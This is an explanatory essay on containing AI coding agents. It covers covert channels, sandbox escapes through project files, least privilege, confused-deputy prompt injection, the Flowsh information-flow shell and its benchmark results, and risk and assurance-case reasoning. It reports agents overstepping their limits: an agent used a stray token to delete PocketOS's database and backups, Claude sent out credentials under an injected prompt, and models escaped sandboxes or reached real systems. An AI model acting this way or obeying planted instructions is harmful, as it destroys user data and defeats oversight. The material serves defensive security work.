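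*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes the problem of using someone else's program without letting it pass your data to its owner. The program might save the data in a file that its owner can read, or send the owner a message. It could also hide a few bits in the bill for its services. Even with these routes blocked, it could vary how heavily it uses the computer, and another program could read the message from the changes in speed. Lampson called this last kind of route a covert channel, because nobody intended it to carry information.

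Complete isolation would close every channel, but Lampson considered it impractical. He thought a designer should list and block every channel, but doubted there was any rigorous way to find them all in even a moderately complex system. As an easier alternative, he suggested limiting how much data a covert channel can carry.

Such a limit helps more when the secret is larger. A channel that carries c bits per second takes k/c seconds to leak a k-bit secret. At one bit per second, a 256-bit key leaks in a little over four minutes, while a one-gigabyte database would take about 250 years.

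Covert channels matter only if an attacker also has a program that can observe the computer. On a developer's laptop, sending data through an approved host is probably easier. Covert channels are a more realistic concern on a server that strangers share.

### Files that leave the sandbox

An agent's work is useful only if people and programs outside the sandbox use it, and the sandbox doesn't limit what happens when they do. For example, a sandboxed command can change the project's Makefile, because the project is writable. If the developer later runs `make test` in an ordinary terminal, any harmful command in the new Makefile runs with all of the developer's permissions, even though the sandbox enforced its policy correctly.

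Editors, git and build tools can also act on a project's files, sometimes without anyone typing a command. *Top AI coding agents can be easy victims to sandbox escapes* (Fadilpašić, July 2026) reports on weaknesses of this general kind in leading coding agents.

The same mistake can occur in the harness. Codex started a program for an untrusted project before the model's first turn. The program ran outside the sandbox, even in read-only mode, because Codex itself had consulted the project's settings.

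Cursor reduces the risk by protecting certain files inside the project, including some git settings, the editor's configuration and Cursor's own configuration. This helps with files that other programs are known to trust, but it can't cover source code, which the agent has to be able to change and which somebody will eventually run. The developer has to review changes to the code or run the finished program in a sandbox too.

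### What a proven kernel costs

Anderson's third requirement is the hardest for today's sandboxes to meet. Linux has tens of millions of lines of code, although any one computer uses only part of it. Nobody has analysed all of that code, and people still find serious flaws in it, as they have in the eBPF verifier.

In 2009, seL4's developers reported a machine-checked proof that the kernel's roughly 8,700 lines of C code behave as specified. The proof took about 20 person-years, including time spent building tools, and about 11 of those went into work specific to seL4. At 20 person-years for 8,700 lines, a proof for ten million lines would take about 23,000 person-years, and the effort probably grows faster than the code.

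Even this proof depends on the assumptions described earlier, such as correct hardware and start-up code. Later proofs show that seL4 can also keep one program's data secret from another, but its developers acknowledge that these proofs don't cover timing channels. The proofs therefore don't rule out Lampson's last example, in which a program signals by changing the computer's speed.

seL4 is also small because it leaves out most of what Linux provides. File systems and most device drivers run as separate programs on top of it, and make, Python and compilers normally expect a system such as Linux. A practical design could run Linux in a virtual machine on seL4 and give the agent that machine. The kernel proof would then support the separation between the agent's machine and everything else on the computer, though the software that manages the virtual machines would need its own assurance.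 Linux would still enforce any limits inside the agent's machine, including a rule that makes `data` read-only.

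## Least privilege and tracking where data flows

A sandbox limits what a command can do on the user's computer, but a password can let the same command act on other computers. If a command can reach a company's database server and has the password, the sandbox on the user's laptop can't stop it from deleting the customer records. Preventing this requires limiting what the password permits or keeping the password away from the agent.

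### Least privilege and the bound it gives

By 1975, computer scientists had formulated least privilege, the principle that a program should have only the permissions it needs for its task. They combined it with two principles about enforcement, fail-safe defaults and complete mediation.

Fail-safe defaults apply the idea of fail-closed matching to permissions, so a program has no access until someone grants it. Complete mediation means checking every access to every object, as Anderson also required. A system that reuses the result of an earlier check may allow access that someone has since revoked.

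Least privilege limits the damage from any command. Let A be the set of actions that a command's permissions allow, including everything it could do with any password or key it can find. Then:

**For every s and every σ: Direct(s, σ) ⊆ A**

Direct(s, σ) is the set of actions that command s itself carries out when it starts in state σ. It excludes later consequences, such as what happens when a developer runs a program that the command has altered. The bound holds whether the command comes from a mistake, an attacker or a misaligned model, and nobody has to read the command first. The bound assumes that the operating system and every service enforce their permissions correctly. The user also has to know what A contains to benefit from it.

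### With and without a production password

Suppose that `make test` runs tests that begin by emptying every table in a database. This is normal for a database that exists only for testing. The tests take the database's address and password from an environment variable, and by mistake the variable points to the production database, which holds the real customer records. The outcome depends on the password:

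| Production password within the command's reach | Reading customer records | Emptying the tables |
|---|---|---|
| None | fails | fails |
| Read-only | works | fails |
| Full access | works | works |

If the agent has no production password, the tests fail and the customers' data is safe, even if nobody has read the Makefile. A read-only password prevents the deletion but not a leak. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* notes that a company can deploy an agent with read-only database access far more broadly than one that can write to production.

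Some services don't offer a read-only password. Datta (2026) explains in *Railway's security incident* that anyone with the connection details for Prisma Postgres, a hosted database, can read and change all of it. A developer therefore has to give an agent either full access to the database or none, but can give it a separate test database to work with.

People can easily misjudge what a command can reach. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. According to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, the agent was working in a test environment when a login didn't match. It searched unrelated files, found an access token, and used it to delete the database and its backups. The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets* quotes the founder, Jer Crane, as saying that PocketOS had created the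 token only to add and remove web domains. The company didn't know that the token also permitted deleting storage at Railway, its hosting provider.

The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”* reports that PocketOS eventually recovered the data, and warns that some details come from the chatbot's own account. If Crane's description of the token is right, the setup violated least privilege in two ways, because the agent could read a token that its task didn't need and the token permitted far more than its purpose required.

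### Using a key without seeing it

An agent can't leak a password that never enters its sandbox. In February 2026, Anthropic tested an agent that could reach credentials. A researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a malicious prompt, and Claude sent a file of cloud credentials to an outside server in 24 of 25 attempts. Checks based on the user's wishes didn't help, because the instructions came from the user. Anthropic concluded that only limits on files and network access would have prevented the leak.

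But agents often need to log in to something. When Claude Code runs in Anthropic's cloud, it uses a proxy to work with GitHub, where many developers store their code:

1. Inside the virtual machine, git sends its request with a scoped credential, one that carries limited permissions.
2. The proxy, outside the virtual machine, verifies the credential and checks the request.
3. If the request is acceptable, the proxy replaces the credential with the user's real GitHub token and forwards the request.

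As Anthropic first described it, the proxy let the agent push code only to one configured branch, a separate line of work within a project. Anthropic's current documentation, *Cloud environments*, describes different limits. The proxy refuses to delete branches and answers requests to GitHub's programming interface only for projects attached to the session. It doesn't limit which branches a push can update, and Anthropic tells users to set that limit on GitHub. A user who relied on the original description would therefore be wrong about which branches the agent can push to.

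Anthropic offers a similar service for other keys. A proxy adds the key to a request after the request leaves the virtual machine, so the agent can use the key but not copy it. The agent can still misuse the key, however. If PocketOS had stored its token this way and listed Railway as a permitted host, the agent could have deleted the database anyway.

Permission to contact a host can also be broader than it looks. Anthropic's office agent, Claude Cowork, has to contact Anthropic's own servers. Someone showed that hidden instructions in a file could make Claude upload the user's other files to an attacker's account on those servers. The sandbox's proxy let the files through because the destination was on its approved list. Anthropic now regards approving a host as a "capability grant", which gives the agent every function available there. The proxy now passes only requests that carry the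 session's own token.

### The confused deputy

Even a program that needs all its permissions may use them on behalf of the wrong person. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, from 1988, describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Tymshare's compiler had permission to write in its own folder, where it recorded usage statistics. The company also kept its billing records there. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

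Hardy traced the problem to the compiler's two sources of authority. It was meant to use the user's permissions for debugging output and its own for statistics, but it had no way to specify which it was using. Tymshare added a way to choose between the two, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy became convinced that capabilities, the unforgeable tokens that SHILL also uses, were the solution. A user would then give the compiler a token for the output file instead of a name, so a user without a token for the billing file could not direct output to it.

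Prompt injection puts an agent in the compiler's position. An attacker who plants text on a web page usually can't open the user's files, but the agent can, so the attacker tries to make the agent misuse its permissions. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) makes this comparison, and *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) summarises the problem: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." Removing permissions the task doesn't need limits the harm, but the attacker can still misuse the rest.

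Capabilities would have worked for the compiler because its code used each token for a fixed purpose. But a language model receives the user's request and the attacker's text together and has no reliable way to separate instructions from data. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, therefore calls such models "inherently confusable". He recommends limiting the system's actions by means that don't depend on a language model. He also cites a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model should have only a person's permissions while it processes that person's text.

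Taken literally, this rule would block almost everything an agent could do after it read a stranger's web page. A practical system has to determine which actions become dangerous at that point.

### When two harmless actions leak a secret

Suppose an agent is comparing a confidential design with published research. It has to read `design.md` and download papers from the web. Each action is harmless by itself, but if a paper contains an attacker's instructions, the agent might put the design into its next web request. Fixed permissions must either forbid one of the actions, which makes the task impossible, or allow both, which allows the leak.

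Information-flow control avoids this choice by making permissions depend on what a program has read. By 1975, a system called ADEPT was already automatically giving each new file the highest secrecy level of the data that went into it.

*Flowsh* describes a shell of the same name that does this for AI agents. Every file and web response has a label that marks the data as trusted or untrusted and lists who may read it. When a command uses several pieces of data, Flowsh joins their labels. The result is trusted only if all the data is trusted, and only people who may read every piece may read the result. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one file and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read something made from both.

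Writing ⊔ for joining labels, the label of a command c is:

**L(c) = L(context) ⊔ L(arguments) ⊔ L(files) ⊔ L(hosts)**

The context is the conversation that led to the command. The arguments term covers stored values the agent inserts into the command, and is omitted if there are none. The last two terms cover every file the command or its child programs open and every host they contact.

In the example, suppose the agent has so far read only the user's request, which is trusted and contains nothing secret. It runs one command that reads `design.md` and then downloads a paper. The user and the research team may read the design, and everyone may read the paper, but the paper is untrusted. The label becomes:

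**(trusted, everyone) ⊔ (trusted, {user, team}) ⊔ (untrusted, everyone) = (untrusted, {user, team})**

In the tested settings, a command may contact a host if the command's label is trusted or if the host is among the permitted readers. When the download starts, the label is still trusted, so Flowsh lets the request through. The downloaded paper then makes the label untrusted, so Flowsh blocks any further request to a public site. If the command had downloaded the paper without reading the design, everyone would be allowed to read its data, and Flowsh would let later requests through.

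Under a similar rule for files, a command with an untrusted label may write in the project and the temporary folder, except to protected files such as the shell's start-up file and scripts that git runs automatically.

### Reversible and irreversible effects

Flowsh runs each command in a Bubblewrap sandbox, where an eBPF program in the kernel records every file the command opens, instead of trying to predict those files beforehand. Flowsh treats opening a file as reading all of it. If too many records arrive at once, Flowsh pauses the command to catch up. If it still loses a record, it assumes the command may have read any file and gives the command the most restrictive label. All network traffic goes through a proxy, so Flowsh can add a host's label before the command receives any data from that host.

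Like Tether, Flowsh keeps file changes separate from the real files until the command has finished, then applies them if the policy permits them all. If the policy forbids any, Flowsh asks the user to accept or reject the whole set, since applying only some could leave the project inconsistent. For example, if a command renames a file and updates a protected settings file to match, applying only the renaming would leave the settings pointing to a file that no longer exists.

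A network request can't be undone once the server has received it, so Flowsh checks each request before sending it. This includes requests that only fetch a page, because the address can contain secret data. If Flowsh blocks a request, the command continues without it, and the agent learns which host the command couldn't reach. The agent can then ask for access to that host for its next command, and the user decides before that command starts.

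When Flowsh applies file changes, it stores the command's label with the changed files. If the agent saves notes on the design and the paper, a command that opens those notes a week later inherits their restrictions, even in a new conversation.

A staged file change is reversible only until Flowsh applies it. Suppose the agent runs `make test` and the Makefile deletes the folder `data`. The tested settings permit any change inside the project except to protected files, so Flowsh would apply the deletion without asking. If `data` were added to the protected files, Flowsh would ask first only if the command had used untrusted data.

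### Fewer approvals and fewer completed tasks

The researchers tested Flowsh on 17 tasks from office work and software development, and on 89 shell tasks from a benchmark called Terminal-Bench. An agent using the model GPT-6.2 Sol attempted each task three times. They compared Flowsh with three sandboxes:

- Lax permits everything but asks before every shell command.
- Standard limits files and hosts in much the same way as Claude Code, and also asks before every shell command.
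- Strict never asks, but it blocks all file writes and lets shell commands contact only package repositories, which distribute software.

An ideal approver answered the requests, refusing any action that an attack had influenced and approving all the others. The results for harmless tasks were:

| Protection | Work tasks completed | Approvals per completed task | Terminal-Bench tasks completed | Approvals per completed task |
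|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lax | 96.1% | 6.7 | 77.5% | 9.7 |
| Standard | 76.5% | 5.7 | 64.4% | 10.0 |
| Strict | 47.1% | 0 | 1.9% | 0 |
| Flowsh | 88.2% | 1.2 | 67.8% | 0.4 |

Flowsh needed 5.8 times fewer approvals per completed task than the Lax sandbox on work tasks and 22.5 times fewer on Terminal-Bench. But its completion rate was lower, by 7.9 percentage points on work tasks and 9.7 on Terminal-Bench. Lax is also a weak baseline for approvals, because it requires them even for commands that only read. A checker that allowed a list of read-only commands would need fewer approvals, so Flowsh's advantage over it would be smaller.

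On Terminal-Bench, Flowsh completed 26 fewer of the 267 runs than Lax. In 21 of the runs that Flowsh failed, the task required a program to keep running in the background. Flowsh stops every program when the command that started it ends, so this limitation may explain most of the difference. Flowsh also made tasks take 17% to 34% longer.

The researchers then planted attacks in emails, web pages and other untrusted sources. In 11 of the 19 attack cases the goal was to overwrite a protected file, and in the other eight it was to send out private data. The researchers assumed the worst about the model: once the attacker's text reached it, the attacker controlled everything it wrote. With the ideal approver, no attack succeeded against any of the protections. The test without an approver shows more of a difference:

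| Protection | Attacks that succeeded | Work tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Lax | 51 of 51 | 94.1% |
| Standard | 3 of 39 | 76.5% |
| Strict | 0 of 39 | 47.1% |
| Flowsh | 0 of 40 | 58.8% |

Flowsh's policy forbids both of the attackers' goals, so the absence of successful attacks mainly confirms that the software enforced the policy in these cases. Flowsh completed all 18 runs that used only trusted data but only 12 of the 33 that involved untrusted data, which accounts for the entire drop in completed tasks. An agent that has to read strangers' emails and use confidential files therefore still needs someone to approve some of its actions.

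Flowsh may make that person's job easier. In 39 of 45 attack runs with the ideal approver, Flowsh's first request concerned the attack itself, so the approver hadn't already answered a series of harmless requests. The researchers haven't yet tested whether real people make better decisions with Flowsh.

### Why a monitor has to block harmless requests

Suppose two programs each read a secret that is either 0 or 1 and send a 1 to a public server. The first always sends 1, while the second sends the secret, which happens to be 1 this time. Flowsh records the same file and the same message in both runs, but only the second program leaks the secret. The recorded messages would differ only if the secret were 0.

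Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, developed a theory of such policies. An ordinary policy about runs permits some runs and forbids others. A policy about secrets has to judge the whole set of runs that a program could produce, and Clarkson and Schneider call this kind of policy a hyperproperty. One of their examples says, in simplified notation, that a program's set of possible runs T is acceptable if:

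**For every t in T, there is a t′ in T with no secret inputs and Public(t′) = Public(t)**

Public(t) is everything in run t that an outsider can supply or observe. The policy requires that for every run t there is a run t′ that uses no secrets and has Public(t′) = Public(t). A monitor observes t but can't determine whether t′ exists.

Schneider's stricter rule, which forbids sending messages after reading a file, would stop both programs, including the harmless one that always sends 1. Flowsh's rule is less strict because it depends on which files the command read and whether any of its data was untrusted. But if both programs had also read an untrusted web page, Flowsh would still have to block both. To tell them apart, it would need to track data inside each program, which requires separate tools for different programming languages and can slow programs down.

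The researchers think a reliable record of the order of file accesses would help Flowsh avoid some other false positives. If a command writes a file and then reads a secret, Flowsh gives the file the secret's label, although the secret can't have influenced what was written.

### What Flowsh's protection depends on

Flowsh's protection depends on correct labels. In their tests, the researchers labelled all content from package repositories as trusted. If an attacker published a harmful package in one of these repositories, an agent that had read nothing untrusted could install it, and Flowsh would let the package send confidential files anywhere. The researchers also assume that the agent's configuration, the sandbox and the user's computer outside it are trustworthy.

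Flowsh applies one label to everything a host supplies. GitHub hosts both a company's own code and code from strangers, so marking it as trusted is risky, while marking it as untrusted leads to extra prompts. Flowsh also doesn't support some kinds of network traffic.

The tested settings offer little protection against the agent's own mistakes, because they let commands labelled as trusted send confidential data to any host. No attacker appears in the reports about PocketOS. If everything that agent had read was labelled as trusted, Flowsh would have allowed its deletion request. Users can remove this exemption for trusted commands, but they will get more prompts. With the exemption removed, Flowsh would have prompted the user about the deletion request, provided that the file containing the token was marked as private. A token that could only manage web domains would have prevented the deletion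 regardless of the labels.

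## How security engineering treats the risk that remains

An agent could still destroy or leak a company's data even if the company uses a careful checker, a sandbox and a password with narrow permissions. The checker may miss a command, the kernel may have a flaw, or the password may permit more than anyone realised. Security engineers call this *residual risk*, which the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines as the "portion of risk remaining after security measures have been applied". Another definition in the same entry adds that the organisation must have documented and carried out its responses to the risk.

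### Reduce, avoid, transfer or accept

An organisation can respond to a risk in four ways, according to Quinn, Ivy and colleagues (2025), in *Prioritizing Cybersecurity Risk for Enterprise Risk Management*, which is also NIST guidance. Here they are for an agent that might delete a customer database:

| Response | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce | Make the harm less likely or less severe | Give the agent a read-only password |
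| Avoid | Stop the activity that creates the risk | Keep the agent away from the database |
| Transfer | Share the consequences with someone else | Buy insurance |
| Accept | Do nothing more, but keep monitoring the risk | Record who accepted the risk and why |

Quinn and colleagues compare risks by multiplying the likelihood of a loss by its size. In one of their invented examples, a company has a 75% chance of losing a $2,000 computer from its reception area, an exposure of $1,500. The company accepts this risk because the computer holds nothing confidential. In another, a manufacturer faces a 37% chance that outsiders will corrupt its products at a cost of $1 million, an exposure of $370,000. The manufacturer avoids this risk by keeping its production machines off every other network.

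Ignoring a risk amounts to accepting it without saying so. Quinn and colleagues note that many security incidents became notorious because senior leaders didn't know that lower-level managers were accepting serious risks. A developer who allows every shell command on a company laptop likewise accepts a risk on the company's behalf, perhaps without its knowledge.

### Security boundaries and defence in depth

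Software vendors have to decide which flaws to fix. In its servicing criteria for Windows, Microsoft defines a security boundary as a logical separation between the code and data of domains with different levels of trust. One boundary separates ordinary programs from the kernel, and another separates virtual machines from each other. If someone reports a serious enough flaw that lets an attacker cross a boundary, Microsoft intends to issue a security update or guidance.

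Microsoft contrasts boundaries with defence-in-depth features, which add protection but may have design limitations that prevent them from fully stopping a threat. It doesn't promise to fix a bypass of such a feature, though it may do so in a later version. One such feature, User Account Control, asks for an administrator's consent before system-wide changes, much like a coding agent's permission prompt. Another, AppLocker, is meant to stop unauthorised programs from running, much like an agent's list of allowed commands.

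Microsoft intends to fix bypasses of a stricter feature, Windows Defender Application Control, unless they use a program the policy permits. The same exclusion for a command checker would cover many of the harmful uses of inspection tools that Li tested, because the policy in those tests permitted the tools.

According to Microsoft, bypassing a defence-in-depth feature poses no direct risk by itself, because the attacker must also cross a security boundary or use another technique, such as tricking the user. This reasoning applies when the checked commands run in a sandbox. Without a sandbox, a command that gets past the checker has all the user's permissions and can delete the user's files without crossing a boundary. How serious a bypass is can therefore depend on whether the user runs commands in a sandbox.

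### Why best-effort checks get security advisories

Li counted 171 advisories about ways to bypass command approval, or nearly eleven a month. Yet vendors describe command matching as best effort. If a check was never a security boundary, it may seem odd to publish a security advisory when someone bypasses it.

The two practices are compatible. A vendor can fix a known flaw without promising that there are no others, and a bypass can directly harm users who have no sandbox. But a steady stream of fixes may lead users to think the vendor treats the check as a security boundary. Microsoft's criteria reduce this confusion for Windows by stating what the company intends to fix for each feature. A similar list for a coding agent would be more useful than a general disclaimer.

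The number of advisories depends partly on how many people look for flaws and report them, so it doesn't measure how often checkers fail. Most of the 171 advisories are about OpenClaw, whose source code anyone can study.

Some flaws may never be fixed. Li reported the newly found ones to vendors on November 22, 2026, but the maintainers of Roo Code and Continue, two of the eight agents, had already archived their projects. People who still use these agents have to protect themselves another way, switch to a different agent or accept the risk.

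### Multiplying the layers

A rough calculation can show how much each layer of protection contributes:

**expected yearly loss = tasks × attempt rate × checker's miss rate × sandbox's failure rate × loss per incident**

For the attempt rate, we can borrow a figure from Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos 5.2 in a deliberately weakened sandbox. The model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, as reported by Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. The other numbers here are assumptions. The agent does 1,000 tasks a year, the checker misses 10% of harmful attempts, the sandbox fails to contain 1% of those, and each incident costs $100,000:

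**1,000 × 0.031 × 0.10 × 0.01 × $100,000 = $3,100**

| Protection | Incidents per year | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31 | $3,100,000 |
| Checker only | 3.1 | $310,000 |
| Sandbox only | 0.31 | $31,000 |
| Both | 0.031 | $3,100 |

With both layers, the company would expect one incident in about 32 years. It would lose nothing in most years and $100,000 in a bad one, so the average of $3,100 a year understates the risk to a company that couldn't survive a $100,000 loss. Quinn and colleagues also caution that multiplying likelihood by impact conveys only part of a risk. The calculation leaves out damage that the sandbox permits, such as the deletion of the project's `data` folder.

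The 1% for the sandbox is a guess, but the true figure isn't zero. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw. They then reached the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic reports that in external testing, its own Mythos 5.1 used a sandbox flaw to read files outside its environment.

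### Why the test rate is not a field rate

The earlier model Mythos 5 used outside credentials or files in 39% of scenarios. At that rate, the expected loss with both layers would be $39,000 instead of $3,100. Changing the model can therefore matter more than improving the checker, so a company should redo the calculation whenever it changes models.

But neither percentage shows how often the model attempts harmful actions in ordinary work. Anthropic deliberately weakened the sandbox, so the model may have had opportunities that a normal sandbox wouldn't give it. A developer's tasks may also differ from the test scenarios, and the figures don't count mistakes such as deleting the wrong folder inside the project. The model may also have behaved better because it suspected a test. According to Pogorelec, Mythos 5.2 voiced this suspicion more often than other recent Claude models, and Anthropic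 acknowledges that this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict.

Figures from real use can also make a task look safer than it is. Anthropic found some kinds of unwanted action by Mythos 5.1 in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. A completion is a single response from the model, and an agent may need hundreds to finish a task. At 0.01% per completion, a task with 200 independent completions would have about a 2% chance of at least one such action.

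### When the layers fail together

The multiplication works only if the 1% is the sandbox's failure rate for the commands that the checker misses. A test of the sandbox on its own may not measure that rate.

Li's results for Codex show how large the error can be. With allow rules, the checker missed 71% of the harmful uses of inspection tools, while the sandbox, tested separately, contained them all. But the allow rules also switched off the sandbox, so it would have contained none of the commands that the checker missed. The combined failure rate would therefore be 71%, whereas multiplying the two separate failure rates gives zero.

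Suppose that one miss in five has a cause of this kind in the earlier example. The sandbox's failure rate for missed commands is then:

**0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.208**

The expected loss rises from $3,100 to about $64,500. Even if only one miss in a hundred has a shared cause, the expected loss nearly doubles. The more reliable the sandbox is otherwise, the more of the remaining risk comes from shared causes.

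A mistaken belief can also be a shared cause of failure. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. This mistake removed the network limit while the cyber safeguards of released versions were also off, as is standard in such tests, and the instructions gave the models a reason to treat real systems as simulated.

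Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case of similar or worse severity. All four incidents occurred in tests built by the same partner, so the risk in those tests was much higher than the average of four in 481 million.

Designers can make shared failures less likely by giving each layer different information. In Claude Code's auto mode, one detector scans what the agent reads for planted instructions and warns the agent about them. The classifier that reviews the agent's actions never receives that text. Anthropic argues that this makes getting past both much harder, because text that fools the agent can't directly fool the classifier.

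### When an attacker looks for the misses

An attacker can choose a command that the checker is known to miss. Suppose that the company in the example also faces one attack a year from someone who has already tried a command on their own copy of the agent. The miss rate for that attempt is 100%, so it adds:

**1 × 1 × 0.01 × $100,000 = $1,000**

This one attempt adds about a third as much to the expected loss as the 31 ordinary attempts combined. If the attacker also knows how to escape the sandbox, the attempt adds $100,000.

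A command that gets past the checker on one computer will often work on others running the same version with the same settings, so many customers could suffer losses at the same time. This makes the risk harder to insure. Insurance also can't restore customers' trust, as Quinn and colleagues point out.

### How low is low enough?

NIST's guidance lets each organisation decide how much risk it will tolerate. British health and safety law sets a stricter test, which engineers call ALARP, for "as low as reasonably practicable". The Court of Appeal explained the test in *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner who died when part of an underground roadway collapsed. It held that an employer must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble a precaution would take, and may omit the precaution only if that sacrifice would be grossly disproportionate to the risk.

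A company could choose to apply the same test to its agents. In the example, adding a sandbox to the checker reduces the expected loss by $306,900 a year and may take only a few hours to set up, so the company should clearly add it. Suppose a separate computer for the agent costs $5,000 a year and would remove the remaining $3,100 of expected annual loss. The computer would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test, but the ALARP test might still require it, because $5,000 isn't grossly more than $3,100. Hiring someone for $100,000 a year to prevent the same loss would be grossly disproportionate.

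In industries such as rail and nuclear power, engineers set out their reasoning in an assurance case, which consists of a claim about a system, evidence, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim. They specify the setting in which the claim applies and state the argument's assumptions so that a reviewer can challenge them. A guarantee needs an argument that covers every command within the guarantee's limits, but an assurance case can also use measured error rates to support a weaker claim.

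### An assurance case for an agent on a laptop

Suppose that a developer runs an agent on a laptop with no access to production systems. The claim might be:

**Shell commands run by the agent can't change files outside the project or read the developer's private keys, and the developer can recover any saved work they delete.**

| Part of the claim | Argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Outside files stay unchanged | The kernel blocks writes outside the project | A test write fails, and commands don't run if the sandbox can't start |
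| Private keys stay unread | The sandbox hides the folder that contains them | An attempt to read a dummy key fails |
| Saved work is recoverable | A server keeps a copy that the agent can't delete | The developer has recently restored a project from it |

UT Austin's course includes a test like the first one. Students ask Codex to write a file outside the permitted folders, refuse its request for approval, and confirm that no file has appeared. Such a test can reveal a wrong setting but not an unknown flaw in the kernel. The network settings are also worth checking, because Microsoft notes that the sandbox for Copilot sessions in Visual Studio Code allows outbound connections by default.

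The checker isn't in the table because the claim should hold even if the checker allows everything. That requires every command, including approved ones, to stay in the sandbox. If the developer lets some commands run outside it, the case also has to cover whoever approves them.

Some risks remain, such as a kernel flaw, a leak of project files through an approved server, or harmful code that the developer later runs in an ordinary terminal. The developer can reduce them further or record that they are acceptable.

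### An assurance case for an agent with production access

Now suppose that an agent helps to run a company's website and can query its customer database. The laptop's sandbox can't support the main claim, because the agent needs to reach the database and any deletion would happen there. A reasonable claim is:

**The agent can't change or delete customer records, and if it takes the website down, staff can restore the site within an hour.**

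The first part depends on permissions. The agent has only a read-only password for the database, and it can't reach any password that permits more. The evidence would include an inventory of every password and token within the agent's reach, and a test in which the database refuses to delete a dummy record. PocketOS had no accurate inventory because it didn't know what its token permitted. For the second part, staff could shut down a copy of the website and time how long they take to restore it.

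The claim leaves out leaks. The agent can read customer records, and nobody can reliably undo a leak. The company could hide names and addresses from the agent, or record the remaining risk and accept it.

Deny rules and a reviewing model can support the second part by making outages less frequent, but the company should rely on them only as much as their measured miss rates justify. If people approve the agent's changes, the company also needs evidence of how reliably those people catch errors, such as the share of planted errors they find.

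If the agent needs permission to change customer records, the first part of the claim fails. The case then depends on the reviewers and backups the agent can't delete. A company that finds this too weak can avoid the risk by having the agent write changes for an engineer to apply.

The company also needs a plan for stopping the agent. Microsoft's guide advises users to check for background commands and scheduled runs, and to revoke any exposed credentials. Clearing the agent's saved approvals doesn't revoke those credentials.

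### What is a checker for?

People who build and teach these tools disagree about whether a checker belongs in the security argument. Li's benchmark suggests that the case for including one depends on the checker. No attack succeeded against ShellPlan and few succeeded against a reviewing language model, but most succeeded against Roo Code's checker. Anthropic argues that its classifier "doesn't need to be flawless to be valuable". It considers auto mode a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise skip permission checks, but "arguably a regression" for those who carefully approve every action.

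UT Austin's slides place less weight on the checker. They separate what an agent can touch from when it must ask permission, and they rely mainly on the sandbox to limit what it can touch. In this view, an allow rule doesn't block anything and only lets the agent skip a permission prompt. The advantage is that the security argument doesn't depend on predicting what a Bash command will do.

Each view applies to different effects of a command. If the sandbox blocks all changes outside the project, a checker adds little protection for those files and mainly reduces approval prompts. But the sandbox may still let a command delete the project's `data` folder or overwrite a branch on a server. The checker may be the only automatic protection against those actions, so the safety argument should include its error rate.

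A third view is that checkers do harm by creating false confidence. Microsoft's guide warns users not to treat fewer prompts "as evidence that actions are safe". A user who trusts the checker may not bother with a sandbox, and the earlier example shows what that could cost. Suppose that everyone would use a sandbox if there were no checker, for an expected loss of $31,000 each. After the checker arrives, a share x of users give up the sandbox. The average loss is unchanged if:

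**x × $310,000 + (1 − x) × $3,100 = $31,000**

This gives an x of about 9%, so in this example the checker does more harm than good if more than about one in eleven users give up the sandbox because of it. For people who would never have used a sandbox, the same checker reduces the expected loss from $3.1 million to $310,000. The vendors' figures on approvals and blocked commands don't show how many users are in each group. Vendors can prevent much of this harm by turning the sandbox on by default and keeping it on for commands the checker approves.
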